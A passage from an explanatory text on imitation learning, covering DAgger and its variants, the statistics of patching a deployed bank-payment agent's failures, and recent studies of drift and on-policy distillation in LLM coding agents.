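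In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each action. The learner used four linear classifiers, one per button, and received 5,000 labeled states per round for 20 rounds. Its score was the average distance Mario covered on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before it reached one, so its runs had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger's runs contained those states, and Mario learned to get free.

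The Mario experiment also varied how quickly the expert's share of the actions shrank. DAgger reached 2,980 when the expert acted only in round 1 and 3,030 when the expert's share halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that a little help got Mario past the few obstacles where he kept getting stuck, which made the data more varied. When the share fell by only a tenth per round, the learner improved much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended.

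The third task, with a dataset of about 6,600 handwritten words, was to read each word letter by letter, using the previous predicted letter to help predict the next. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the learner's own guesses, reached 85.5%. The gain is small, probably because an earlier prediction affects only a small part of the next input.

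DAgger did well in these tests with far fewer rounds than the theorem requires, and with simple linear policies that surely couldn't reproduce the experts exactly. But failure did no lasting harm in these tests, because the racing game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track and Mario could always start another stage.

### Counting what a mistake costs

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. At the bank, picking an account that returns an error and paying the wrong company would each count as one mistake. Ross and Bagnell describe a worse case, a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert's advice is to go straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner trained only to agree with the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

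Their alternative is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which labels actions by their later cost. In each run, the learner acts up to a randomly chosen step, tries out some action there, and then hands over to the expert, who finishes the task. The system records the total cost from that step on. Training on many such records teaches the learner to pick the action after which an expert would do best. With enough rounds,

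J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_class.

Here ε_class is the average later cost per step that the best single policy adds by not taking the best action in each state, assuming the expert takes over after each action. The recoverability constant u does not appear because the training data already include the later cost of each mistake.

These records are slow to collect. A 50-step run gives DAgger 50 labels and AggreVaTe one, so Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. Somebody also has to carry out the bad actions to measure their consequences, which at the bank would be acceptable only in a simulator. The method can also fail when the expert is much better than the learner. If the expert can safely drive a short, narrow road between two cliffs, the records will show that road as the better choice. A learner that can't drive it will take it anyway and fall,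 even though it could have managed a longer, safer road.

### An expert who can answer in any state

DAgger needs labels for whatever states the learner reaches, and people may find these hard to give. Laskey and colleagues asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more for one version of the robot. For the DAgger version, they watched half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts and marked what it should have done. The robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained with DAgger.

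Part of the trouble was the quality of the labels. When five of the students later tried to reproduce their own controller movements by marking a video, their labels correlated with the original movements at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. The robot also reached parts of the table that a competent run never visits, and getting back took complicated maneuvers that were harder to learn. The study was small and used only two rounds of DAgger, so the 20-point gap may not carry over to longer training.

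Random mistakes by the expert, by contrast, favor DAgger's kind of data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* considers an expert who takes a wrong action at random in some fraction of steps, and a learner meant to perform as well as the expert would without those mistakes. Once that fraction exceeds about 1/T, where T is the number of steps in a run, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with T. With a 20% error rate, only about one 50-step demonstration in 70,000 contains no mistakes. If the expert instead labels the states the learner reaches, the label for each state is still right most of the time, and the number of runs needed grows only as T². The students' labels may have been wrong in consistent ways, though, and more data wouldn't correct that.

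Whether the extra labels are worth collecting depends on u. Foster and colleagues, who found no general advantage in interaction when the learner can represent the expert, counted fully labeled runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead. Their version of DAgger labels one state from each run and then updates the policy. By their bounds, it beats cloning if labeling one of the learner's states takes less than R/u times as much effort as one step of demonstration, where R is the maximum total reward for a run. With 50 steps that can each earn 1 and u = 3, that limit is about 17 times as much effort. If one mistake can be as bad as losing the whole run, R/u is 1 and the advantage disappears. On several simulated walking and running tasks, the method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

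### An expert the learner can follow

Laskey and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data in 100 small grid worlds with a perfect simulated expert. DAgger did clearly better when the learner was a linear classifier that couldn't represent the expert's policy. The two methods did equally well when the learner was a deep decision tree that could represent it. This fits the theory, since a learner that can copy the expert accurately rarely strays far from the expert's states.

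But a weak learner doesn't always benefit from DAgger. In another of their simulations, a robot had to reach a target in a region where it weighed one unit, next to a region where it weighed four. The expert used a different linear rule in each region, and the learner could represent only one. Demonstrations never entered the heavy region, so with cloning the learner picked up the light region's rule, which was all it needed. DAgger's early policies strayed into the heavy region, which added expert labels from there to the training data. The learner then had to fit a single rule to both regions and never matched the expert. In the grid worlds, data on a weak learner's mistakes helped it cope with them, but here that data used up its limited capacity on states it didn't need to visit.

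Extra rounds also can't make up for information that only the expert can see, such as whether an account is joint. The resulting disagreement stays in ε_N, and giving the model that information would help more than collecting more labels. The same applies when the expert is a larger language model, as in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, if it has information that the smaller model lacks.

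### Letting a person take over

DAgger has to put a half-trained policy in control, which is dangerous in a real car. Letting a human expert drive part of the time helps less than one might expect, because a driver who keeps gaining and losing control feels a lag in the steering and may overcorrect, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger*. In their variant, human-gated DAgger, the learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only these recoveries go into the training data.

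Kelly and colleagues compared cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger on the task of weaving between parked cars. All three started from 10,000 labels and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, possibly because the human's labels got worse as the learner took more control. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the data from the real car are too limited for firm conclusions.

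The learner was a group of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the human took over. They used the later records to set a warning threshold. In simulation, runs that began in states above the threshold had 12 times the collision rate of those below it, and 20 times the rate of leaving the road. *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help when its networks disagree or when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task.

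Letting the expert take over for safety weakens the link to the theorem, which assumes labels from the states the learner reaches when left alone. The expert may carry the system far from those states during a long takeover, as *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes, although methods that use takeovers tend to do well in practice. An early takeover also keeps the learner from reaching the states where it most needs advice, while a late one risks a crash. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), which studies robot-triggered takeovers, identifies their timing as a key factor in how much the policy improves.

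Human gating works only if a person can recognize danger and react in time. A driver can often do so, but a bank agent may send a payment a fraction of a second after choosing the payee. The software would have to hold each payment until a clerk had looked at it.

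## When does fixing an observed failure leave untested states behind?

Most companies fix an agent's failures as people notice them and then put it back to work, rather than running DAgger. Whether the old test results still describe the agent depends on how often its runs reach the point where the fix applies. The value of the fix depends on how well the agent performs after that point. Standard results from probability theory and reinforcement learning make both claims exact.

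### A fix that acts only in some states

Suppose the bank's engineers fix the agent's choice of account with code that acts only when the agent is about to pick an account that can't be used to pay bills. The changed set, B, is the set of states where this code acts. The reach probability, p, is the chance that a run enters B at least once.

Suppose the old and new versions run side by side with the same randomness, like the learner and the expert in the argument about behavior cloning. The customer gives both the same answer to the same message, and both models use the same random numbers to pick their words. Probability theorists call this a coupling. Both versions choose the same action outside B, so the two runs can differ only after entering B. This means that either both runs enter B at the same step or neither does, and if neither does, the runs are identical.

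It follows that p is the same for both versions. Take any event E that a run may contain, such as a payment from a joint account, and write F for the event that the run enters B. Runs that never enter B contain E equally often under both versions, so they cancel:

Pr_new(E) − Pr_old(E) = Pr_new(E and F) − Pr_old(E and F).

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and p, so the difference is at most p in either direction. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004), a tutorial on security proofs in cryptography, calls this step the Difference Lemma. It also gives a version that requires only matching probabilities, not shared randomness. The side-by-side runs are therefore needed only for this proof, and the bound also holds for separate runs in different weeks.

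If 12% of runs enter B, a situation that never occurred before the fix can occur in at most 12% of runs after it. The engineers can estimate the 12% from their old logs before releasing the fix, because p doesn't depend on the version. But they can't learn from those logs what the new version will do after it enters B.

The bound covers a single run that starts from the same mix of tasks and the same database. It doesn't include effects through shared memory or returning customers. It can also overstate the danger, since every run might reach a reworded farewell at step 20 without any of them entering a new state afterwards.

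### A fix that shifts every choice slightly

An edit to the prompt can affect every step, so B may contain every state. If it does, p is 1 and the bound is useless. A different bound uses the size of the shift in the agent's choices. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the old version picks the checking account 70% of the time and the new one 69%, and both otherwise pick savings, the distance is 1%. δ is the largest distance between the two versions' choices in any state.

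A coupling works here too. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and let the old version pick checking if the number is below 0.70 and the new version if it is below 0.69. They disagree only when the number falls between the two, which happens 1% of the time. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, rely on the general fact that one can couple any two distributions at distance δ so that they agree with probability 1 − δ. Two runs that are still together therefore stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − δ, and for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. So

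distance between the distributions of whole runs ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^T ≤ Tδ.

The second inequality holds because the chance of at least one disagreement can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step. For 20-step runs, the limit is 2% when δ is 0.1%, 18.2% when δ is 1%, and 64.2% when δ is 5%. Ross and colleagues use the same argument in their analysis of DAgger to limit how much the states in a run can change when an expert occasionally takes a step.

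Some fixes reach the limit exactly. Suppose an agent never asked the customer needless questions, but a new line in its prompt makes it ask one with probability 1% at each step. Then 18.2% of 20-step runs contain at least one needless question.

The average distance over the old version's states is enough to bound the chance that the two versions diverge during a run, which is useful because nobody can check every state to find the largest distance. As with behavior cloning, the two versions face the same states until they first disagree, so over a run of T steps this chance is at most T times the average. Engineers can estimate the average by feeding recorded states to the new version and comparing its choices with the old one's. If the average distance is 0.5% and each run has 20 steps, at most 10% of runs will diverge.

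A fix can also affect one choice strongly and others weakly. If a prompt line about choosing accounts fully changes what happens in 12% of runs and also shifts every other choice by up to 0.5%, the combined effect is at most 22%. A guard that corrected only the account choice would keep the 12% and avoid the other 10 percentage points.

For an LLM agent, these limits are often too high to be useful, because the model writes free text. If the probabilities shift by 1% for each token, two versions can write a 30-token message differently up to 26% of the time. Most of those differences are harmless, but the limit counts them all. A team can instead treat two actions as the same if they make the same tool call with the same arguments. But this assumes the wording doesn't affect the customer's reply or the agent's later choices, which won't always be true.

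### The bank's fix in numbers

Suppose the bank has logs of 1,000 bill payments. In 120 of them, the agent picked an account that can't pay bills and harmlessly aborted at step 6. Another 60 runs failed at a later step, and 820 succeeded. The engineers fix step 6 and want to predict the result. Of the 880 runs that got past step 6, 93.2% succeeded. If the other 120 succeed at the same rate, about 112 of them will succeed, for a total of about 932.

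But those 120 customers all have several accounts, many of them joint. Suppose 40% of their runs now fail later in the run because the agent moves money without the other holder's approval. Then 72 of the 120 succeed and 48 fail.

| | Before the fix | Forecast | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborts at step 6 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Later failures | 60 | 68 | 108 |
| Successes | 820 | 932 | 892 |
| Total cost | 720 | 682 | 1,080 |

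The success rate still rises from 82% to 89.2%, so a team that tracked only successes would see an improvement. The bottom row uses an assumed cost to the bank of 1 for an abort and 10 for a later failure, after money has moved. The engineers expected the cost to fall by 38, but it rises by 360.

Let f be the later failure rate among the runs that used to abort. Each of these runs used to cost 1 and now costs 10f on average, so the fix reduces the total cost only if f is below 10%. In general, the limit is the cost of an early abort divided by the cost of a later failure. The forecast assumed a rate of 6.8%, but the true rate is four times the limit.

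This calculation ignores the benefit of paying the bill. If each paid bill is worth v to the bank, the break-even rate becomes (1 + v)/(10 + v), which is 18% when v is 1 and 40% when v is 5. If v is above 5, the fix is worth releasing despite the extra failures.

Software testers call it fault masking when one defect hides another. For example, a program may crash before it reaches a second faulty line. In the bank's agent, the wrong choice at step 6 hid the missing approval.

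Medical statisticians call a similar problem competing risks. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* defines a competing risk as an event that prevents the event of interest or changes its probability. For example, patients who stop taking a drug because it doesn't work can't later stop because of side effects. The standard Kaplan–Meier method treats these patients as censored, as if researchers had only lost track of them, so it overestimates how many patients stop because of side effects. The same calculation on the bank's old logs gives a rate of 60/880, or 6.8%, for the later failure, although only 6% of all runs failed that way.

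The engineers used that 6.8% to predict the rate after the fix, but the true rate was 10.8%. They treated the 120 aborted runs as if they had merely stopped watching them at step 6. This is reasonable only if where a run stops is unrelated to how it would have continued, an assumption that *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* describes as crucial for many methods. Here, the runs that aborted at step 6 were all for customers with several accounts.

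According to *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, researchers can't generally treat competing events as removable, because a world without them is often impossible to create. The bank's engineers have an advantage over medical researchers because their fix removes the competing event, which lets them run the agent without it and count the failures.

### What the gain from a fix depends on

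Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that splits the total effect of a change in policy into contributions from each step. It uses a quantity called the advantage. To find a fix's advantage in some state, let the new version take one action there and the old version finish the run. The advantage is how much better the average result is than if the old version had also taken that action. The performance difference lemma is then

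V(new) − V(old) = A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T,

where V is a version's average result per run and A_t is the average advantage at step t over the states that the new version reaches at that step.

Kakade and Langford state the lemma for endless runs in which later rewards count for less, and the course note *Performance Difference Lemma* states it for a fixed number of steps. The proof uses the same chain of mixed policies as the uTε bound, with the new version of the agent in the learner's place and the old version in the expert's. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) extends the lemma to processes in which the next step can depend on the whole history, as it does for an LLM agent. The extension also allows blocks of several steps, so a team could compare two versions of an agent one stage of a task at a time.

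In the bank's example, the advantage is zero outside B because both versions act alike there. At step 6, the old choice never leads to success, while choosing the right account and then letting the old version handle steps 7 to 20 succeeds 60% of the time, a gain of 120 × 0.6 = 72 successes. But choosing the right account also raises the average loss from 1 to 4, adding 120 × 3 = 360 in total, so the fix has a positive advantage when measured by successes and a negative one when measured by losses.

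Schulman and colleagues point out that, by the lemma, a change can't make the average result worse if its advantage isn't negative in any state. So leading the agent into new states isn't harmful in itself, but there is a risk that engineers will misjudge the advantage, because it depends on steps they may not have seen.

The states in the lemma are those that the new version reaches, which matters when a release changes more than one step. Suppose the bank also teaches the agent to get the other holder's approval at step 12. In the old logs, only 10 runs reached step 12 with a joint account that needed approval, and all 10 failed. Once the first change gets the agent past step 6, another 48 such runs reach step 12 and fail, for a total of 58. The second change could therefore add up to 58 successes, rather than the at most 10 we would estimate from the old logs. A harmful change at step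 12 would also do far more damage than we would estimate from those logs.

Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. To fix it, they propose starting runs from a wider range of states than the agent reaches on its own, including states a good policy would visit. The bank could start test runs for customers with several accounts at step 7, with the right account already chosen.

When a change is small, the old states are a good enough guide. Schulman and colleagues show that an estimate based on them accounts for the first disagreement between the two versions but not for the effect of later ones, so the error comes from runs with at least two disagreements. Over a run of T steps, their bounds for each step add up to at most 2δ²T(T − 1) times the largest advantage. For 20 steps, the estimated success rate is off by at most 7.6 percentage points if δ is 1%, and by less than 0.1 points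 if δ is 0.1%. This is one reason to limit the size of each update. The bound doesn't help with the bank's fix, which changes the choice completely whenever it acts.

### When a fix opens little

A fix that ends the run or hands it to a person creates no further steps for the agent. For example, a guard might pass every payment from a joint account to a clerk. But stopping a run partway can leave its task half done. Suppose the agent moves money from savings to checking at step 11 and pays the bill from checking at step 13. If a new guard stops the run at step 12, the bill stays unpaid and the money is in the wrong account, a combination that no completed run produced. If the customer then opens a new chat, the next run starts from that state. The guard will also stop some runs that would have succeeded. With the costs above, and ignoring the value of a paid bill, stopping is worthwhile only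 if more than 10% of the stopped runs would have failed later.

Another kind of contained fix puts the agent back in a state that the tests already cover. If a lookup fails because of a network fault, the tool's code can retry it and pass on only the successful answer. The model then sees what it would have seen without the fault, so the rest of the run has the same distribution as an ordinary run from that point. This is much harder once the model has seen the error. For example, if a guard rejects a savings account, the agent might take the rejection message to mean that the customer's accounts are frozen. Joint accounts cause a different problem, because the balance check at step 7 may look the same as usual even though the bank's rules for the payment are different.

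It also helps if few runs reach the fix, because the average extra cost per run is at most the probability that a run reaches the fix times the largest extra cost a single run can incur. If a fix acts in 5 runs out of 1,000 and the worst later failure costs 10, it adds at most 50 to the bank's total of 720. If the agent can send a large sum to the wrong company after the fix, at a cost of 1,000, the limit is 5,000. The probability of reaching a step can also go out of date when another step changes. Before the fix to step 6, 1% of runs reached step 12 with an account that needed a second approval. Afterwards 5.8% did, although nobody had edited step 12.

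Finally, a fix may lead the agent to work it already does well. The bank's engineers thought theirs would, because the agent had succeeded in 93.2% of the runs that got past step 6. But those runs involved other customers, so they provided little evidence about customers with joint accounts. Evidence that the agent does the later work well has to come from runs like the ones the fix allows to continue.

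Teaching an agent an expert's correct action can make it perform worse if it can't carry out the steps that follow. Suppose a bill is larger than the balance of any one of the customer's accounts. A clerk would pay part of it from checking and the rest from savings, which works 98% of the time. The agent has always declined such requests, which does 1 unit of harm. The engineers ask the clerk what the agent should have done and teach it to make the first payment. The agent then loses track of what is still owed. Half the time it gets the second payment wrong, and each such error does 10 units of harm. The average harm would be 0.2 if a clerk finished the job, but it is 5 when the agent does. Until the agent can manage both payments, it would do better to hand these customers to a clerk.

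Ross and Bagnell's example of a narrow road between two cliffs, which shows a weakness of their AggreVaTe method, has the same structure. They also describe SEARN, an earlier method in which the learner itself finishes the run after each trial action. This estimates the action's consequences more realistically, but they say it can be impractical, and SEARN users usually let the expert finish anyway. For a deployed agent, the relevant result is the one it gets when it finishes the task itself.

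### Patching failures compared with DAgger

Patching and DAgger both use states from an agent's own runs, but DAgger uses far more of them. In the bank's 1,000 runs, the 120 aborted runs had 6 steps each. If the other 880 had 20 steps each, DAgger would require a clerk to label all 18,320 states. A team that patches the account failure looks at the 120 states where the agent picked the wrong account.

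Successful runs can contain mistakes that haven't mattered yet. Suppose a clerk checks before every payment whether anyone else must approve it, and the agent never does, which is harmless when the account has a single holder. DAgger's labels would show the disagreement in all 880 runs that got past step 6, and the team could retrain the agent before many customers with joint accounts got that far. A team that looks only at the aborted runs would find out about the missing check when payments from joint accounts began to fail.

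In the aborted runs, a single round of DAgger misses the states after step 6, just as a patch does, because the agent never reached them and the clerk could not label them. DAgger covers these states by repeating the process. Once the retrained agent gets past step 6, the same 120 tasks produce 1,680 further states, which the clerk also labels.

Teams also patch failures repeatedly, but often only after somebody reports the next one. If an agent has three defects and each ends the run before it reaches the next, fixing them all takes at least three releases, and customers may find the second and third defects.

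DAgger's guarantee concerns a policy's error rate on all the states that the policy reaches. It doesn't extend to patching, because recorded failures aren't a fair sample of those states. A patched agent could handle every recorded failure correctly and still have become worse elsewhere. A team that patches failures can still adopt two of DAgger's practices by rerunning old tasks live and being willing to go back to an earlier version.

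The main argument for patching is that it saves labeling time. At ten seconds each, 18,320 labels would take a clerk about 51 hours, while 120 would take 20 minutes. A compromise is possible if a fix acts only in a known set of states. By the reach-probability argument, runs that never enter that set are the same as before, so the team can run the new version on the 120 affected tasks and have the clerk label every step after the fix. This takes 1,680 labels, or less than five hours, and covers all the states that the fix has opened on those tasks. For a prompt edit, nobody can list the affected tasks in advance. But the two versions first act differently in states that the old one already reaches, so comparing their actions on the old logs can show which tasks to label first.

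## Do LLM agents drift, and does training on their own states help?

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far agents that fix software bugs drift from the stronger model they learned to copy. The stronger model, or expert, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The learners, called students, were two smaller models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B), already trained by behavior cloning on the expert's runs. The researchers picked 10 bugs at random and collected 50 runs from each model.

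An embedding model then turned the whole history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar numbers. For each turn, the researchers drew groups of 10 histories and described each group by its average, μ, and its covariance, Σ, which records how the numbers spread and vary together. They compared student groups with expert groups using the Fréchet distance:

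|μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The first term is large when the averages are far apart, and the second when the spreads differ (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Groups of the expert's own runs stayed very close to one another, so chance variation doesn't explain the increase.

The curve shows that the student's histories move away from the expert's, which isn't always bad. The same would happen if the student found the bug by an unusual but sound route. Ten histories are also too few to estimate a spread in 4,096 dimensions. Still, a company could use the same method to compare two versions of an agent with only a set of runs from each.

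### Errors that stay in the record

A model may make more mistakes when its earlier ones are in its context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models did the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

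A constant error rate would also make long runs fail. To rule this out, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, presumably because of the length of the text, while models with more than 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly. But the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, including the largest ones. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

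The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them to succeed at tasks. Another is that the record kept their earlier answers but not their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn from scratch. Telling models to check their previous answers helped much less, partly because the checks filled the context window.

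Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, but in this task the next total depends only on the previous total. A bank agent that could see only its last five steps might forget whether it had checked the customer's identity. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer, although the models were small or old and the tasks were artificial.

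Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning contributed to about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These estimates are rough, because an agent can repeat a mistake without the first one causing the second.

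Removing errors from an agent's record can make the agent less accurate if the errors remain elsewhere. It would be harmless in the adding task, where nothing exists outside the record, but a real agent's mistake may also be in a database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, restored agents partway through a task, edited the record and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 carry on. In 319 of these situations, an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. With the original record, the models got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers changed the record to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, accuracy fell to 44%. When they left the mistake visible and added a note giving the correct value, accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length.

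A second experiment changed the receipt that an agent got after writing to a database. When the write hadn't happened, a false report of success cut task completion from 45% to 28%. When it had happened, a false report of failure cut completion from 49% to 38%. If the write had added a new row, Claude Sonnet 5 responded to the false report of failure by adding the row again about half the time. The true and false receipts also differed in wording, and the note and the rewritten record differed in who appeared to have supplied the value, so falsehood may not explain the whole effect. But an agent that trusts its receipts will act on a false one however carefully it reasons. A fix that summarizes or tidies the history should therefore keep the record of any error whose effects remain.

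### Letting the expert finish the run

Students trained by cloning get no practice in continuing from histories like their own. Lauffer and colleagues provide it with a method they call on-policy expert corrections. The student starts a task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the expert takes over and finishes it. The expert isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. If the finished code passes its tests, the researchers add the run to the training data, but they train the student only on the expert's turns. The student's turns remain in the input, so the student learns what the expert would do after turns like its own. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and then the expert found and fixed it.

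DAgger would have had the expert say what to do at each of those 29 turns. With expert corrections, those turns go unlabeled, so the student learns to recover from a bad start but not to avoid one. This may be why a mixture of corrected runs and ordinary expert runs worked better than either alone. The method also loses DAgger's guarantee, because many of the training states come after the expert has taken over. Its advantage is that every run ends in a patch (a proposed code change), which the researchers can test to see whether the expert's rescue worked.

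The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to resolve. The 32B student solved 31.2% of them at first and 36.0% after training on 3,000 more expert runs. When it trained instead on fewer runs, 961 corrected and 961 expert, it solved 39.0%. Raising the number of expert runs in that mix to 2,000, which still kept the total below 3,000, brought it to 40.0%.

Two details of the method mattered a lot. One is masking, which leaves the student's own turns out of the training targets. The other is a filter that removes runs in which an agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. The researchers tested the 7B student on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of issues.

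| | 7B student, SWE-bench Lite | 32B student, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Full method | 17% | 40.0% |
| Without masking | 17% | 31.8% |
| Without the filter | 11% | 36.4% |

Without masking, the 32B student lost nearly all the gain because it also learned to imitate its own weaker actions. The filter removed only 8.5% of the runs for the 7B student and 3.6% for the 32B student. Those runs had all passed their tests, but leaving them in made the 7B student worse than before training. A company that trains its agent on successful runs could similarly reinforce bad habits.

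Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late takeovers, with 372 corrected runs and 372 expert runs in each training set. The student solved 31% of the issues after training on takeovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. They conclude that later takeovers help more. That would make sense if late takeovers start from histories less like any in the expert's own runs, but the difference between the earliest and latest groups is 8 issues out of 500, which could easily be chance.

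### DAgger with a language model as the expert

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, researchers at Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich stayed closer to the original algorithm. A coin toss at every turn decided whether the expert or the student acted, and the expert labeled every state. The expert was a 30B coding model, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training ran for five rounds of 512 tasks each.

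The same paper compares this with three common ways to train an agent. Supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning on the expert's successful runs. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the student attempts each task several times and learns from the attempts that did better than the others. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and the expert scores each of the student's tokens by how likely the expert would have been to write it. The researchers also tried a variant in which the student acts for a random number of turns and the expert finishes. This closely resembles the corrections of Lauffer and colleagues, except that the expert also labels the student's turns. The table gives the share of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified, excluding 34 that wouldn't run on the researchers' system.

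| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Expert finishes the run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from copying the expert, which fine-tuning also does. DAgger beats fine-tuning by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger one, a little over a quarter of the total gain in each case. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since fine-tuning used only 684 successful runs and GRPO only 293 tasks. But DAgger also did better when the researchers gave the methods equal amounts of training data. On 100 of the issues, the 4B student reached 26% with DAgger, while fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

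They also measured how much each student disagreed with the expert in the states the student itself reached. This is closer to the error rate in DAgger's theory than a distance between histories is. Their measure, reverse KL divergence, averages log(p/q) over the tokens the student writes, where p is the probability the student gave a token and q is the probability the expert gave it. With fine-tuning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, so the student was getting worse at matching the expert in its own states. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. A value of 0.10 means the student typically gave its chosen tokens about 11% more probability than the expert did, and 0.126 means about 13% more.

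DAgger's guarantee probably doesn't explain these results, because it covers only rounds in which the expert's share has dropped to about one turn per run. Here the expert took all the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three. Even at 60%, the student has only a 1% chance of taking the next five turns on its own, so it rarely gets far into situations created by its own mistakes. The experiment does show that some exposure to the student's mistakes is better than none.

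The scores are far below the state of the art. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used runs from agents that solved 75.6% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. Small student models make many mistakes and have much better models to learn from. A company whose agent runs on one of the strongest models has no stronger model to act as its expert, and would have to rely on people, extra information or tests.

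### When the expert follows the student's mistakes

On-policy distillation trains only on the student's own states, as the theory seems to recommend, but it did worse than DAgger with the expert acting most of the time. One reason is that weak students fail early, so much of the expert's feedback is on hopeless runs. Another is that the expert is also a language model, so its advice depends on the history it is given.

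*UOPD* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as the dominant recipe of its kind, but notes that a student's errors can build up over several turns and make the expert's guidance worse. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) uses the expert's advice selectively for the same reason, since early mistakes lead to histories in which the expert is less reliable. DAgger's theory avoids this problem by defining the expert's answer as correct in every state.

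*State-OPD* (2026) traces part of the problem to the student's written reasoning. The expert appeared to agree increasingly with the student as a run went on, but the trend reversed when the researchers removed the student's earlier reasoning from the expert's input and left the student's responses unchanged. The expert had apparently been relying on the student's account of the task. The low divergence in the DAgger experiment may therefore overstate how much the student learned, because the gap in a long run can also be small when the expert is following the student.

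According to *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), some methods now give less weight to the expert's advice where it seems unreliable, while others change which histories the expert is given. They may start with short runs and gradually lengthen them, or begin each run with turns the expert wrote. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) mixes expert turns into the student's runs to bring them back to situations familiar to the expert. All of these give up some of the student's own states to get better advice. A bank that asked an LLM to review its agent's failed runs would face the same choice. It could at least show the reviewer only the agent's actions and results, without its reasoning.

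### The failures that remain

Training changed how the students failed as well as how often. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* used Claude Opus 4.7 to read each unsolved run of the 4B student and assign it one main cause. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of issues on which the student submitted a patch from 52.1% to 97.6%, but syntax or runtime errors rose from 6.6% to 20.3% of the patches that failed to solve the issue.

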